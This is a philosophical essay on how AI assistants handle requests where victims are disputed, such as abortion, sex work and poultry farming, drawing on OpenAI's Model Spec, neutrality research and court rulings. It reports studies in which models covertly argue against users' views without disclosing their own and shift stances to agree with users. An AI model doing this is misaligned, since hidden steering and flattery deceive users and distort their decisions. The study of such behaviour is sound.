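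A state that bans abortion imposes an answer on people who disagree, even if its officials never say when life begins. An assistant that books a woman's abortion appointment only acts on an answer, because opponents can keep arguing and a doctor who objects can still decline to treat her. Refusing doesn't impose an answer either, since she can phone the clinic herself.

The Liberal Currents essay defends neutrality as a limit on how a state may use its coercive powers, and such a limit does not apply to an assistant that merely withholds help. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, think that the philosophical arguments about whether neutrality is possible and desirable also apply to private developers. But they point out that American companies have free-speech rights. A developer that builds a Catholic or vegan assistant does no more than the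 publisher of a Catholic or vegan magazine does.

Comparing an assistant with the state makes the assistant look better than it should in one respect, because the comparison covers only the effects on users. If the embryo or the chicken is a victim, it gains nothing from the user's freedom to look elsewhere. People who believe there is a victim will think that an assistant that helps is taking part in the harm, however little it coerces anyone.

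Developers have much less power than states, but they also have less right to use it on other people's behalf. Laborde would have citizens settle disputes about status by democratic procedure, but nobody votes on an assistant's rules. Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, warns that whoever controls an assistant can change its political behaviour without notice or any external check. Timoneda compared two versions of xAI's Grok and found that the newer one no longer moved towards liberal users' views on abortion but still moved towards conservatives'.

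An assistant can also influence users without asserting anything. In *Advising or Convincing?*, Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026) made six models choose a side on each of 220 contested questions. When the researchers then asked for an argument for a particular side, every model argued either side at almost full strength. But when a simulated user leaned one way and wanted help thinking the question through, the reply criticised the user's position one-sidedly 46% of the time if the model had chosen the other side, and 16% if it had chosen the same side. In 85% of these critical replies, the model never mentioned having a view. The models differed a good deal, but all of them pushed their own views hardest on moral dilemmas.

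An assistant's hidden bias matters less to a patient who only wants a list of clinics. If she asks whether to go through with the abortion, a hidden bias could matter more than an open opinion, because she can't discount a view she doesn't know is there.

### Users, providers and deference

Premise 4 is persuasive mainly because hundreds of millions of people use these systems, so a small effect on each can add up. Suppose, using invented figures, that a million women ask an assistant to find an abortion clinic, it refuses them all, and one in a hundred gives up as a result. Then 990,000 women would still get abortions and 10,000 would not. The assistant would have settled the matter for those 10,000, probably the women with the least time, money or confidence, without persuading any of them that abortion is wrong.

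If all the main providers drew the line in the same place, going elsewhere would be harder. At present their models often disagree, at least in the opinions they express. *MillStone* (2025) reports near-unanimous agreement among models on 26 controversial issues, about a quarter of those tested, but on 12 issues some models were more than 80 percentage points apart. Abortion divides them too. Timoneda ran 7,500 scripted conversations, most of which revealed the user's views before asking for the assistant's. On whether abortion should be legal, the six systems behaved very differently:

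- OpenAI's GPT took a position in 93% of its answers. On a scale from 0 (always illegal) to 10 (always legal), they averaged 8.4 for strongly liberal users and 4.8 for strongly conservative ones.
- Google's Gemma took no position in any of its 900 answers.
- Anthropic's Claude took one in 35% of its answers to strongly conservative users and in about 3% of its answers to everyone else.
- Grok, DeepSeek and Mistral usually declined, but shifted towards the user's side when they did answer.

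Users who want a different kind of assistant can also find one, since some pro-life groups have built their own chatbots, according to the anti-abortion journal Human Life Review. But none of this shows that providers differ over practical help, because six assistants that disagree about abortion law might all still find the patient a clinic.

Evidence about how far users defer to assistants is mixed. Pradhan and colleagues cite experiments in which a model's advice changed people's judgements even when they knew it came from a bot, and another in which ordinary conversation had no detectable effect. Small effects may still grow as people influence one another. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) found in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* that models shifted the opinions expressed in social media posts when asked to improve the posts while preserving their meaning.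 One model tilted posts in favour of abortion. When the researchers simulated its use across a real Twitter network of about 80,000 people, average opinion moved by up to 8.9 times the model's initial bias. That figure assumes that 60% of users let the model edit everything they posted, and it describes a possible effect rather than an observed one.

The same researchers found a real example of fiat in a feature on X that uses Grok to explain posts. They ran X's published instructions on 78 posts about abortion, half pro-life and half pro-choice. Grok's explanations supported the pro-life posts more often than the pro-choice posts. Most of the difference came from one of X's four guidelines, an instruction to challenge "mainstream narratives". Without it, the difference was no longer statistically significant. The guideline doesn't mention abortion, and whoever wrote it may never have considered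 the subject, yet it affected what readers learned about it.

An assistant that openly declines to help doesn't fully settle the question for users if others will help them. It comes closer to settling it when users have few alternatives or can't tell that anyone is steering them.

### Research on neutral answers

Fisher and colleagues argue that complete political neutrality is impossible, because a moderate view is still a view and doing nothing favours whichever side is already stronger. The three requests illustrate the second point. If an assistant refused to help whenever a victim was disputed, the patient would stay pregnant for longer, which favours opponents of abortion. The same policy would hardly affect the poultry industry, which has plenty of other advisers and benefits from the existing system.

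They propose eight ways to approximate neutrality instead. In a single answer, an assistant can refuse, give related information without answering, present every reasonable view, or label its own bias. A whole system can treat all users alike, mirror each user's outlook, or publish its leanings. The eighth is a market of many systems with different biases, which would give users a choice. Each technique has drawbacks. For example, refusal treats viewpoints fairly but leaves people without help, and presenting every reasonable view requires someone to decide which views are reasonable.

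Deciding which moral questions get a direct answer and which get a survey of views can mean taking a side in a dispute about status. Fisher and colleagues tested several models on rights in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, where they thought a direct answer was appropriate, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet surveyed different views in 68.8% of its answers. They are surely right about the right not to be enslaved. But Lee thinks an embryo's right to life is just as basic, and a developer who offers balance on that right but not on the other has judged that Lee is wrong. Timoneda points out more generally that neutrality is itself a position on how to handle political speech.

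Most of the eight techniques also concern what an assistant says. It can describe three views of the embryo in one answer, but when a user asks it to book an appointment, it either books it or doesn't. An assistant that mirrored its users would help everyone who asked, since they presumably all want the appointment, so mirroring doesn't offer a middle course either.

*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) defines a neutral answer as one that wins as much approval as possible from people on both sides while keeping the two sides' approval equal. The researchers had 7,434 Americans rate answers on 20 issues. Answers with one short paragraph for each side did well, with approval on average less than 10% lower than for answers that took the rater's side. On abortion, however, approval was 26% lower among conservatives, and the researchers attribute large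 drops like this to disapproval of including the other side at all. We should expect this from people who think abortion kills a child, since few of us would want a balanced pair of paragraphs about infanticide. Like a vote, the measure also leaves out fetuses and chickens, because they can't give or withhold approval.

In *Position*, Kazeev and Phan (2026) argue that it is dangerous to make respect for everyone's values the main aim. They want fixed minimum standards of accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, with "legitimate value tradeoffs" allowed once those are met. All three requests meet those standards, but anyone who calls abortion a legitimate tradeoff has already rejected the view that it is homicide.

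### Doctors, barristers and librarians

Several professions have had to decide what to do when some of their members think a client's request would hurt someone. Britain's Abortion Act 1967 lets doctors and nurses with a conscientious objection refuse to take part in abortions, except in emergencies. In some places pharmacists may decline to supply emergency contraception. If somebody else will treat the patient, an objector can act on her own view of whether anyone is harmed without preventing the patient from acting on hers. Professional rules therefore often require objectors to tell patients where else to go, though some objectors think even this makes them complicit.

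In 1988 the House of Lords ruled that the exemption did not cover a doctor's secretary who had refused to type a letter referring a patient for an abortion, because typing a letter is not taking part in the treatment. The patient wants similar clerical help from the assistant. The ruling shows that a legal system can give weight to conscience without treating everyone who handles the paperwork as a participant. But the judges were interpreting a statute, so their ruling doesn't show that the secretary's moral objection was mistaken.

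The analogy with objecting doctors is poor in other ways. The exemption protects a doctor from having to live with doing something she thinks is terrible, and an assistant probably doesn't need that protection. One doctor's objection also leaves her colleagues free to help, whereas a developer's rule applies to every copy of its assistant. *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (2026) lists conscientious objection as an example of a machine declining a command, but assumes that the user should be able to override it. If a patient could override a doctor's objection by repeating her request, the objection would be closer to a warning than to a refusal.

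Barristers in England and Wales follow almost the opposite rule, which is reproduced in the Legal Services Board's *Reflections on the cab rank rules* (2023). A self-employed barrister must accept suitable instructions from a solicitor or other professional client, whatever she thinks of the character, cause or guilt of the person she would represent. She may not refuse because she or the public finds the case objectionable. Most of the exceptions are practical, such as a full diary or an inadequate fee. The rule is meant to give everyone access to legal advice, according to *Statement by Mark Neale, the Director General of the Bar Standards Board*. The Bar of Northern Ireland's *Access to Justice* adds that representing a client does not associate a barrister with the client's opinions.

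Barristers are the clearest example of a profession that helps people without asserting that they are right. But they give up premise 1 to do so, since they don't sort cases by harm. They don't need to, because a court supplies an opponent to argue the other side and a judge to decide, whereas nobody argues for the chickens before the farmer carries out his stocking plan.

Some barristers think the cab rank rule is too demanding, even for barristers. O'Connor (2023), in *Is it time to re-assess the cab rank rule?*, describes a declaration that 18 barristers signed that March, promising not to prosecute climate activists or act for anyone promoting new fossil fuel projects. Most commentators criticised them, though O'Connor finds some of the usual defences of the rule curious. Supporters of the rule also accept that it has limits. Counsel's *The cab rank rule ethical choices* describes its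 authors as "staunch defenders" of the rule but stresses that the rule does not cover foreign work, which matters when a foreign government wants help with something immoral.

Librarians are a closer comparison for an assistant that supplies information. A statement on the freedom to read, reproduced by the State of Oklahoma, says that librarians need not endorse every idea they make available and should not use their own moral views as the standard for what circulates. An assistant could likewise give the patient a list of clinics, or the farmer the research on stocking density. The analogy is weaker when the assistant designs the farmer's shed, because a librarian who lends him a book on poultry leaves the design to him.

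The American Library Association's *Intellectual Freedom* policy makes every library responsible for having a written procedure for reviewing challenged material. Developers could also adopt this practice by letting users and outsiders contest what an assistant agrees or refuses to do, and publishing their reasons for keeping or changing the rules. The rules still wouldn't be neutral, but developers would have to argue for them instead of simply imposing them.

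## How current assistants and their written rules draw the line

OpenAI's Model Spec is a long public document that describes how the company wants its models to behave, both in ChatGPT and in products that other businesses build on them. The October 2025 version illustrates many of its principles with a sample request and examples of good and bad replies (OpenAI, 2025). The company reorganised the document on 29 October 2026, but the 2025 examples are still unusually clear evidence of how a developer sorts moral questions.

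OpenAI started from something close to a harm boundary. It called the assistant a tool for empowering users, wanted to maximise their autonomy as far as was safe and feasible, and listed preventing "serious harm to users or others" among its goals. It departed from a strict boundary by also wanting the assistant to protect users, sometimes from themselves, and by making it a goal to protect the company from legal and reputational damage. A refusal under these rules therefore doesn't always imply that someone else would get hurt.

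### Which moral questions get an answer

By default, OpenAI wanted the assistant to answer moral questions by describing the relevant laws, social norms and cultural perspectives without taking a stance. Its example was whether euthanasia should be legal. It made an exception for violations of fundamental human rights, so the assistant was to say clearly that slavery and genocide are wrong.

| Question | Reply OpenAI wanted |
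|---|---|
| Should euthanasia be legal? | Context and differing views, with no stance |
| Should slavery be legal? | A clear statement that it is wrong |
| Should the wealthy pay higher taxes? | Arguments for and against |
| Is it better to adopt a dog or buy one from a breeder? | Advantages of each |
| Is it okay to enjoy reading hardcore erotica with my wife? | Yes, if you both consent |
| Would it be okay to misgender someone to stop a nuclear war? | Yes |

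The seriousness of a question doesn't explain whether it gets a verdict. A married couple's choice of reading gets one, while euthanasia, a matter of life and death, does not.

The company says it condemns slavery and genocide because they violate human rights. That reason is enough when everyone agrees about who has human rights. It doesn't help with abortion, because applying the exception would first require deciding whether embryos have human rights. The wording also excludes animals. A farmer who treats his chickens badly violates no human right, so the exception could never cover him, even if Regan were right about what we owe to animals.

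OpenAI's second test called for a plain answer when there was no moral ambiguity "or valid opposing perspective". Its examples were easy, such as whether tall people should be allowed to play sports. In harder cases, the result depends on what "valid" means. If it means widely held, the test is about consensus, and an assistant following it in the 1850s would have given a balanced answer about slavery. If it means supported by good arguments, the company has to judge the arguments about embryos and chickens before it can decide whether to stay neutral about them.

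Consensus fits most of the examples better. Hardly anyone now defends slavery, while many people take each side on euthanasia and taxes. The company also told the assistant to give each view attention in proportion to its acceptance and the evidence for it. Evidence alone can't show whether embryos have rights, so the attention each view gets on that question would have to depend mostly on how widely it is accepted.

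The question about erotica doesn't fit, because many religious people think reading it is wrong even within a marriage. OpenAI nevertheless wanted the assistant to tell the husband plainly that there was nothing wrong with it as long as it was consensual, which is Mill's position on private conduct. It labelled a reply "judgmental" for merely asking him to consider whether the habit fitted his values. An assistant that gives OpenAI's preferred answer has a view about what makes things wrong, one that many of the adults Haidt interviewed in Recife would have rejected.

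Perhaps the company was relying, without saying so, on whether there is a victim. The assistant reassures the user when there is nobody to hurt, condemns an act when everyone recognises the victims, and describes several views when people disagree. The example about taxes shows that this can't be the whole explanation, since people dispute taxes for many other reasons. The explanation also leaves some cases open. If a woman asks whether it is all right to sell sex, the answer about erotica suggests that the assistant should say yes, provided she consents, but the answer about euthanasia suggests that it should describe both sides.

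OpenAI admitted that its approach might be controversial, because the assistant may remain neutral on things that some people consider morally wrong. It defended this neutrality by saying that the goal of an assistant is "to assist humanity, not to shape it". But it also held that refusing to discuss a polarising topic "implicitly endorses the status quo narrative". If silence favours existing practice, a balanced answer may too, since a farmer who reads one about poultry will probably go on farming as before. The company could reply that a balanced answer, unlike silence, gives him the arguments against what he is doing, though this helps the chickens only if those arguments persuade him.

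### The dog from the shelter

The question about dogs is the only one in the table that affects an animal's interests. In the reply OpenAI recommended, adoption saves a life, reduces overpopulation and gives a home to a dog in need, though the dog's history and temperament may be less predictable. A breeder offers known traits and a health history, usually at a higher price. The reply ends by suggesting that either could be a good choice.

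The company rejected a reply in which the assistant calls adoption the better choice because many shelters are so full that they put animals down and some breeders care more about profit than welfare. The company objected that the moralistic tone might alienate people who had "valid reasons" for going to a breeder.

The rejected reply is one-sided because it omits the reasons someone might want a breeder. But the recommended reply also takes a position on the moral status of dogs. It counts saving a dog's life as an advantage, which assumes that dogs matter somewhat, and it assumes that a buyer's wish for a particular breed can outweigh a shelter dog's life. This is a version of the view that moral status comes in degrees. Regan would reject it because it gives the dog's life too little weight, and a strict Kantian would ask how saving the dog benefits people.

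Most readers will find the recommended reply reasonable because most people hold roughly this view of dogs. A balanced answer to a question about animals depends on an assumption about how much animals matter, and that assumption is easy to overlook when most people share it.

### Who the rules protect

OpenAI's Spec uses several terms for those the assistant should avoid harming or disturbing, including "others", "people", "third parties", "non-users" and "an individual". The gravest harms on its list of red lines, such as torture, forced labour and child abuse, all happen to human beings. A separate part of the Spec sets limits on help and includes a list of scenarios that OpenAI calls "currently comprehensive". That part mentions neither embryos nor animals. It mentions abortion once, as the subject of a letter meant to persuade 32-year-old Black men to support abortion bans. The concern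 there is political manipulation, so the rule protects the men who would receive the letter.

One rule forbids detailed instructions for activities that could harm "people or property". A farmer's chickens are his property, so the rule protects them against a rival who wants to poison them but not against the farmer. Similarly, the assistant should refuse to help someone break into a clinic and destroy frozen embryos, whether the embryos are people or property. But if the couple who created the embryos want to discard them, whether the rule applies depends largely on whether embryos count as people, which the rule does not define.

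Another rule requires the assistant to try to prevent imminent harm in the real world, and to avoid advice that could cause immediate physical harm "to an individual". Lee would call an embryo an individual, and an abortion booked for tomorrow is imminent, so on his reading the rule would require the assistant to try to dissuade the patient. OpenAI surely didn't intend that, since its examples are a gas leak, unstable scaffolding and a beginner with a chainsaw. But those examples only show what the company had in mind, and they give Lee no reason to accept that the rule doesn't cover the embryo.

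These rules handle the man who wants to secretly hurt his cat more easily than a boundary that protects only people would. The assistant must not facilitate "illicit" behaviour, and cruelty to pets is a crime in many places, so it would refuse him whether or not the cat counts as one of the "others". The same rule doesn't stop the assistant from helping the farmer, because he is acting legally. An assistant can therefore treat the two cases differently without comparing what the cat and the chickens would suffer.

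### Discussing an act and helping with it

The instruction to take no stance covers what an assistant says about a moral question. Different rules apply when a user wants help doing something. The assistant should describe several views when asked whether euthanasia should be legal, but OpenAI wanted it to refuse requests for painless ways to commit suicide and to offer a crisis line number. Neither users nor other businesses can switch off that second rule. Both instructions are defensible, since a person who asks about methods may be in a crisis that will pass, but the refusal isn't neutral in the way the first answer is. The examples under the self-harm rule don't cover a terminally ill woman who lives where assisted dying is legal and wants to find a doctor who provides it.

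Under OpenAI's rules, the assistant should usually just help with lawful acts. In one example, a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company. OpenAI wanted a structured plan that deals with regulation and competition, and it rejected a reply that began with ethical questions for the user to consider. More generally, the assistant should refuse a request only when a rule or instruction with sufficient authority requires it to. This presumption in favour of helping is strong, since it applies even to a product that kills many of its users.

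Smokers choose to smoke, however, so Feinberg could say that the company doesn't harm them as long as they understand the risk. Chickens make no such choice, so the tobacco example supports helping the farmer less strongly than it supports helping the woman who sells sex, though the general rule against refusing covers both cases.

For unlawful acts, the assistant should refuse once a user has shown an illicit purpose, even if it would give the same information in another context. It can calculate the volume of a spherical bomb for someone who is curious but not for someone who says he is buying explosives. OpenAI explained that helping would be "an implicit endorsement" of the behaviour. Defenders of the harm boundary, however, often argue that an assistant can help without endorsing anything. If helping with a crime expresses approval, they would need to explain why helping with a lawful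 abortion does not.

The best answer is probably that people know the assistant will help with almost anything legal, so they infer very little from its help, as with a barrister's. When it makes an exception for an unlawful act, users will reasonably take that as a sign of approval. This is plausible as long as the assistant helps with lawful requests of every kind. If it helped the farmer but turned away the escort, people would start to take its help as a sign of approval too.

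### The three requests under these rules

The assistant can answer the patient's request simply by giving her a list of clinics. In a similar example, a user asks for estate agents in a Texas suburb, and OpenAI wanted the assistant to list them with their contact details. The assistant should suggest professional advice if the patient asks a medical question and check the details with her before booking anything. She may also ask whether to go ahead with the abortion. In the nearest example, a user wonders whether to break up with her boyfriend, and the recommended reply tells her that only she can decide and then helps her think about what has changed. Defenders of abortion would think this kind of reply is right for the patient too, but opponents would say that her decision also affects someone else.

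If the patient lived where abortion is a crime, the assistant would probably have to treat booking one there as illicit. It could still discuss the morality of abortion with her in a balanced way. OpenAI also wanted models to keep providing safety-critical information where needed, and to tell users what kind of content they had left out because of local law. Her embryo and the arguments about it are the same in both places, so the reply changes only because of the law.

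Several rules affect the woman who sells sex without addressing whether the work harms her:

- The assistant should not write erotica outside contexts such as science, news or art. It could describe her hours and prices in the advertisement, and perhaps be suggestive, but it should leave out explicit detail.
- When a user wanted an advertisement for a roommate that said "no white people", OpenAI had the assistant write it without the exclusion. It would presumably do the same if she wanted to turn away clients of a particular race, although almost everyone thinks a woman may refuse sex for any reason.
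- The assistant must not supply private or sensitive information about people, even if it is available online. It can help her plan how to ask for references and tell a friend where she is going, but it may refuse to look into a particular client's past.

The last of these could put her in danger, even though the rule contains nothing against sex work. The client is an undisputed third party and his privacy matters, but a name and a phone number may be all she has to judge whether he is safe. The company said that what counts as private depends partly on context, which would allow an exception if the client has a record of violence.

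One of OpenAI's red lines is that its models should never facilitate human trafficking, but the red line doesn't define trafficking. Suppose a manager asks an assistant to write an advertisement for four women who sell sex. Under a narrow definition, the assistant would need some sign of coercion before refusing, while under MacKinnon's it would have to refuse every such manager. Choosing between these definitions means taking a side in the dispute about sex work.

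The farmer should get his stocking plan. If the assistant began by discussing whether he ought to raise chickens at all, it would make the mistake the company identified in the reply about tobacco. The rules give it no reason to raise the question unless he does.

### Who can change the answer

OpenAI gave each instruction a level of authority. Root rules, such as the one against facilitating illicit behaviour, apply whatever anyone says. The instruction to stay neutral on moral questions has much less authority, and a user or a business that builds on the model can override it. In one example, a business tells the assistant to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and the assistant says no when a user asks whether it believes in affirmative action. By the same reasoning, a Catholic charity could build an assistant that says abortion is wrong, and an animal rights group could build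 one that condemns poultry farming.

The company acknowledged that users might not know someone had changed the default. It restricted such changes in ChatGPT, where people expect objectivity, but gave businesses broad latitude elsewhere. The assistant should also generally argue for any point on the spectrum of opinion when a user asks, so a user who wants the strongest argument that abortion kills a child should get it.

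Businesses can also narrow what the assistant helps with. OpenAI trusted the market to limit this, reasoning that businesses with overly restrictive rules would lose customers. That is reasonable for rules that frustrate users, since an escort whose advertisement one product refuses to write can look for another. But competition won't correct a rule that lets users harm others who can't choose between products. If an embryo or a chicken is a victim, the market gives developers an incentive to ignore it.

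### The October 2026 revision

OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the spec was reorganised because, as models become more capable, they need good judgement in situations their instructions don't explicitly address. The new version is built around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

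Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes two values that bear on who counts. Minimising harm means respecting firm safety boundaries and considering an action's foreseeable consequences. Care includes attending to the circumstances of "those affected" and following relevant social and professional norms. Read literally, "those affected" is broader than "people" and would include a farmer's 20,000 chickens. But attending to the chickens' circumstances is a much weaker requirement than refusing to help someone harm them. Social norms in most places also accept chicken farming, so an assistant that follows those norms has little reason to turn the farmer away, though it might have a reason to suggest better ventilation.

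In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions and judged them similar in philosophy and in practice. The red lines are unchanged, so the gravest harms are still harms to human beings. The explanation of what root rules are for now puts less emphasis on preventing physical harm and more on protecting private information and obeying the law, which Mowshowitz thinks is a bad change. This matters for disputed victims mainly because it is usually easier to establish whether something is legal than whether it harms anyone, so a developer that relies more on the law has less need to ask who the victims are.

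The rule on side effects has also changed. In 2025, a root rule required the assistant to minimise unintended effects and to prefer methods that disturbed users and non-users as little as possible. Mowshowitz reports that this is now a user-level principle, which users can explicitly override. The practical difference may be small. Even the root rule would have done little for a disputed victim, because the death of an embryo or a chicken is part of what the user is asking for, not a side effect.

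The new version also warns models against substituting their own judgement for people's. According to a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, a model undermines human agency if it privately decides what someone "really" wants, or "what future society should choose". An assistant therefore can't refuse the farmer on the grounds that it predicts later generations will look back on factory farming with horror, as some people expect. The warning is sensible, since the prediction could be wrong and nobody gave the assistant the job of making it. But the warning also means that an assistant will tend to be no better than its own society at recognising victims.

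The model may still raise considerations that a user has overlooked, for example by suggesting that someone might regret sending an angry email. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports a new principle about helping users to understand and decide for themselves. If the farmer has said he worries about his birds, the assistant could reasonably tell him what a lower density would cost. If he has shown no such concern, the same information might sound to him like a lecture.

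Mowshowitz's main criticism is that many of the new examples have undisputed answers, so they don't help the model or the reader decide hard cases. The same is true of some older examples, such as the one about whether tall people may play sports. A worked example about an abortion, an escort's advertisement or a poultry shed would show where the company draws the line. It would also commit the company to a position that many of its customers reject, which may be why such examples are rare.

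### What the rules say and what models do

A published rule is only evidence of what a developer wants. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that its production models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec, and KIberblick notes that it said the same about the new version. Guo and Wolfe (2026) released a set of tests for OpenAI in March that measure how well models follow the Spec. Such tests work best where the rules give a clear answer. An evaluator can check whether a model condemns slavery, but she would have to decide what the rules imply about chickens before she could grade its reply to the farmer.

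There is a large gap between rule and behaviour on abortion. Whether abortion should be legal is almost the same kind of question as whether euthanasia should be, so under the rule the assistant should describe the main views and take no stance. Yet in Timoneda's scripted conversations, OpenAI's GPT nearly always took one. The conversations did ask for its opinion, but in one of OpenAI's examples a user asks what the assistant believes about affirmative action, and both recommended replies avoid taking a side.

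GPT's answers also shifted towards the user's politics, although OpenAI had told it not to change its stance just to agree with the user. Shifting like this is worse than staying neutral or openly giving an opinion, because a liberal and a conservative could each mistake the reply for an independent view.

Timoneda measured opinions but not practical help. To compare the two, researchers would need to pair each question about a practice with a request for lawful help with it, keeping everything else about the user the same. For example, they could ask a model whether it is wrong to raise chickens in crowded sheds, then ask it for a plan for stocking such a shed. If the model called the practice cruel and then produced the plan without comment, it would follow the 2025 rules on helping but break the rule on taking a stance.

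## Taking the boundary from law, majority opinion or the user

OpenAI's rules give weight to the law, common opinion and what the user wants, but none of these is the test of who counts as a victim. A developer could make one of them the test, so that the assistant took its answer about embryos or chickens from a statute, a poll or the person asking and never had to judge for itself. Alternatively, the assistant could stop looking for an answer and help both sides of each dispute equally well.

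### Following local law

There is a good case for following the law. Statutes are public, so users can find out in advance what an assistant will do. People in a democracy can campaign to change a law they dislike, which is much harder to do with a company's private opinion about embryos. Following the law also resembles Laborde's advice to settle disputes about status by democratic procedure, and companies have to obey the law anyway.

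The rule gives fairly quick answers to the three requests. The assistant could book the patient's abortion in New York, but not in the 13 American states that ban almost all abortions (Hogenboom-Jones, 2026, *Dobbs' Lasting Impact on Abortion*). It could write the woman's advertisement in New Zealand but might have to refuse in France, where selling sex is legal but buying it has been a crime since 2016. Sex workers' groups say the French law against procuring is broad enough to cover someone who helps a sex worker make a website. The assistant could write the farmer's stocking plan almost everywhere, within any legal limit on crowding.

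The assistant can learn from these answers what people may do, but that is a different question from who is a victim. Judges have had several chances to say who is a victim, and they have usually avoided it by deciding the case on other grounds.

### How courts have handled disputed victims

*Vo v. France* (2004), a European Court of Human Rights case, concerned a woman who lost a wanted pregnancy through a doctor's negligence. France's highest criminal court had held that a fetus can't be the victim of unintentional homicide, though the courts could have convicted the doctor if the child had been born alive and died shortly afterwards. The woman argued that France had failed to protect the right to life, which the European Convention on Human Rights gives to "everyone".

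She lost by fourteen votes to three. The majority held that each state may decide when the right to life begins, because European states disagree about it. They thought it "neither desirable, nor even possible as matters stand" to say in the abstract whether an unborn child is a person. Even if the right did apply, they said, France had done enough by letting her sue the hospital for damages.

Goldman (2020) criticises the judges in *Vo* for deferring to the national legislature, which may have spared them a controversial ruling. But the Convention's institutions had already settled part of the question. They had rejected an absolute right to life for the fetus because it would forbid abortion even when the pregnancy threatened the woman's life. The judges also said that French law could protect the fetus through its mother because the two had the same interests. That was true of a woman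 who wanted her baby, but it doesn't help when a patient wants to end her pregnancy.

When the U.S. Supreme Court overturned the constitutional right to abortion in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* (2022), the majority also wrote that their decision did not depend on whether or when a fetus has rights. They said the Court had "neither the authority nor the expertise" to settle that dispute, and they returned it to voters and legislatures. They accused the dissenters of imposing a theory about when personhood begins, because the old rule made states treat a fetus as having no right to live until it was viable. Breyer, Sotomayor and Kagan wrote in dissent that the ruling curtailed women's "status as free and equal citizens". Both criticisms were right. Whatever the judges said they left undecided, the old rule limited what states could do for fetuses, and the new one lets states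 compel women to stay pregnant.

In December 2020 a hospital patient wandered into a fertility clinic in Mobile, Alabama, and took several frozen embryos out of storage. The cold burned the patient's hand, and the embryos fell to the floor and died. Three couples sued under an 1872 statute that lets parents claim punitive damages for the wrongful death of a minor child. The legal issue was whether the statute covers embryos outside the body, and in *LePage v. The Center for Reproductive Medicine, P.C.* (2024) the Alabama Supreme Court ruled that it does.

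They did so while declining to discuss the "ethical status" of such embryos, because they thought the wording of the statute was clear. Alabama's courts had already held that a "minor child" includes a fetus at any stage. The clinic didn't challenge those decisions and argued only for an exception for embryos outside the womb, so the judges had to decide whether location matters. The couples had also sued for negligence in case a court found that the embryos were property. The court last corrected its opinion in October 2025, and the ruling is unchanged.

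Piatt and Goldsmith (2024), in *LePage v. Center for Reproductive Medicine, P.C*, explain that clinics typically create several embryos because some will fail to implant. A ruling that makes each embryo a child therefore affects ordinary fertility treatment as well as accidents. Less than three weeks after the ruling, Alabama's legislators gave clinics immunity from such claims but did not say that embryos aren't children.

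Suppose a couple in Alabama asks an assistant to write to their clinic and have two spare embryos discarded. Under one part of state law, the embryos are children, while another part protects the clinic that destroys them. The law that counts them as children gives the right to sue to the parents, who in this case asked for the embryos to be destroyed. Alabama law therefore settles who can sue whom, but the assistant would need its own view to decide whether the embryos are victims.

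The European Court of Human Rights reached a similar result in a case about sex work. A group of 261 sex workers argued that France's ban on buying sex endangered them and violated their rights. In July 2024 the court found that the ban did not violate their right to private life, as its notice *Judgment concerning France* records. French policy treats everyone who sells sex as a victim, including people who say they chose to. The judges declined to say whether prostitution can ever be consensual, the main point on which MacKinnon and her critics disagree. They also noted that there was no agreement on whether the dangers the applicants described came from the ban, from prostitution itself or from wider social conditions.

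The Oxford Human Rights Hub's *When Ideology Trumps Rights* objects that the Court relied on the lack of a European consensus and the moral sensitivity of the subject. The legal blog Strasbourg Observers also criticises the Court's use of consensus, and points out that in most European countries neither the seller nor the client is liable. The complaint is fair, because a court could have treated the same facts as broad agreement against punishing clients. An international court has good reasons to be cautious about overruling parliaments, but an assistant that copied its deference would regard the same escort as a victim in France and a worker in New Zealand.

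European legislators have been more willing to answer the status question for animals. The European Union's *Directive 2010/63/EU* (2010) states that animals have "an intrinsic value which must be respected". Before an experiment starts, reviewers independent of the study must weigh the likely harm to the animals against the expected benefits. The Directive also calls for a ban on procedures that cause severe pain that is likely to last and can't be relieved. It covers vertebrates, octopuses and their relatives, and mammal fetuses in the last third of development.

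An assistant could therefore help the scientist with her 200 mice once the reviewers had approved her project. But their approval wouldn't be neutral. The RSPCA's *Harm-benefit analysis* says that how reviewers weigh harms against benefits depends on their own perspectives and priorities. Singer and Carruthers would judge the same application very differently. Nobody can know in advance, either, whether the drug will work.

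The Directive also covers only animals used in science. It requires a review of whether a laboratory chicken's suffering is justified, but not a farmed chicken's, although the two can suffer equally. Legislators may have had practical reasons for this, but an assistant that relied on European law to decide whether chickens matter would reach different answers for laboratory and farmed birds.

### Requests that cross borders

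Suppose the patient lives in a state that bans abortion and wants to use a clinic in a state that allows it. "Local law" could mean the law of either state. The phrase is even less clear if she wants pills by post. Hogenboom-Jones reports that the Supreme Court recently allowed the abortion pill mifepristone to remain available through telehealth appointments, so the patient may be in one state, the prescriber in another and the assistant's developer in a third.

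The European Court of Human Rights ruled on a similar problem in 1992. Ireland at the time prohibited giving out information about abortion clinics abroad, and defended the ban as a way of protecting the unborn. The court held that an injunction against two counselling organisations was disproportionate, again without deciding whether a fetus has a right to life. The ruling supports giving the patient a list of clinics in another state, because a state's power over what happens on its territory doesn't obviously extend to what its residents may know. It didn't cover booking and paying for the appointment, which are closer to the abortion itself.

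Neither choice of law is neutral. If the assistant follows the law of the place where the abortion happens, it helps anyone who can travel, which opponents will see as a way around the ban. If it follows the law where the woman lives, it may add a restriction that the state has not imposed, since a ban on performing abortions need not forbid leaving to have one. The dissenters in *Dobbs* warned that if Congress banned abortion nationwide, an American woman would have to finance a trip to Toronto. Under the first rule, the assistant could then help only women who could afford that trip.

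### Unjust laws

The majority in *Dobbs* said that *Plessy v. Ferguson*, the 1896 decision that let states segregate people by race, was "egregiously wrong" on the day it was decided. The Court took 58 years to reject segregation in schools. During that time, an assistant that relied on the law to decide who counts as a victim would have helped officials assign children to schools by race and seen no harm in it.

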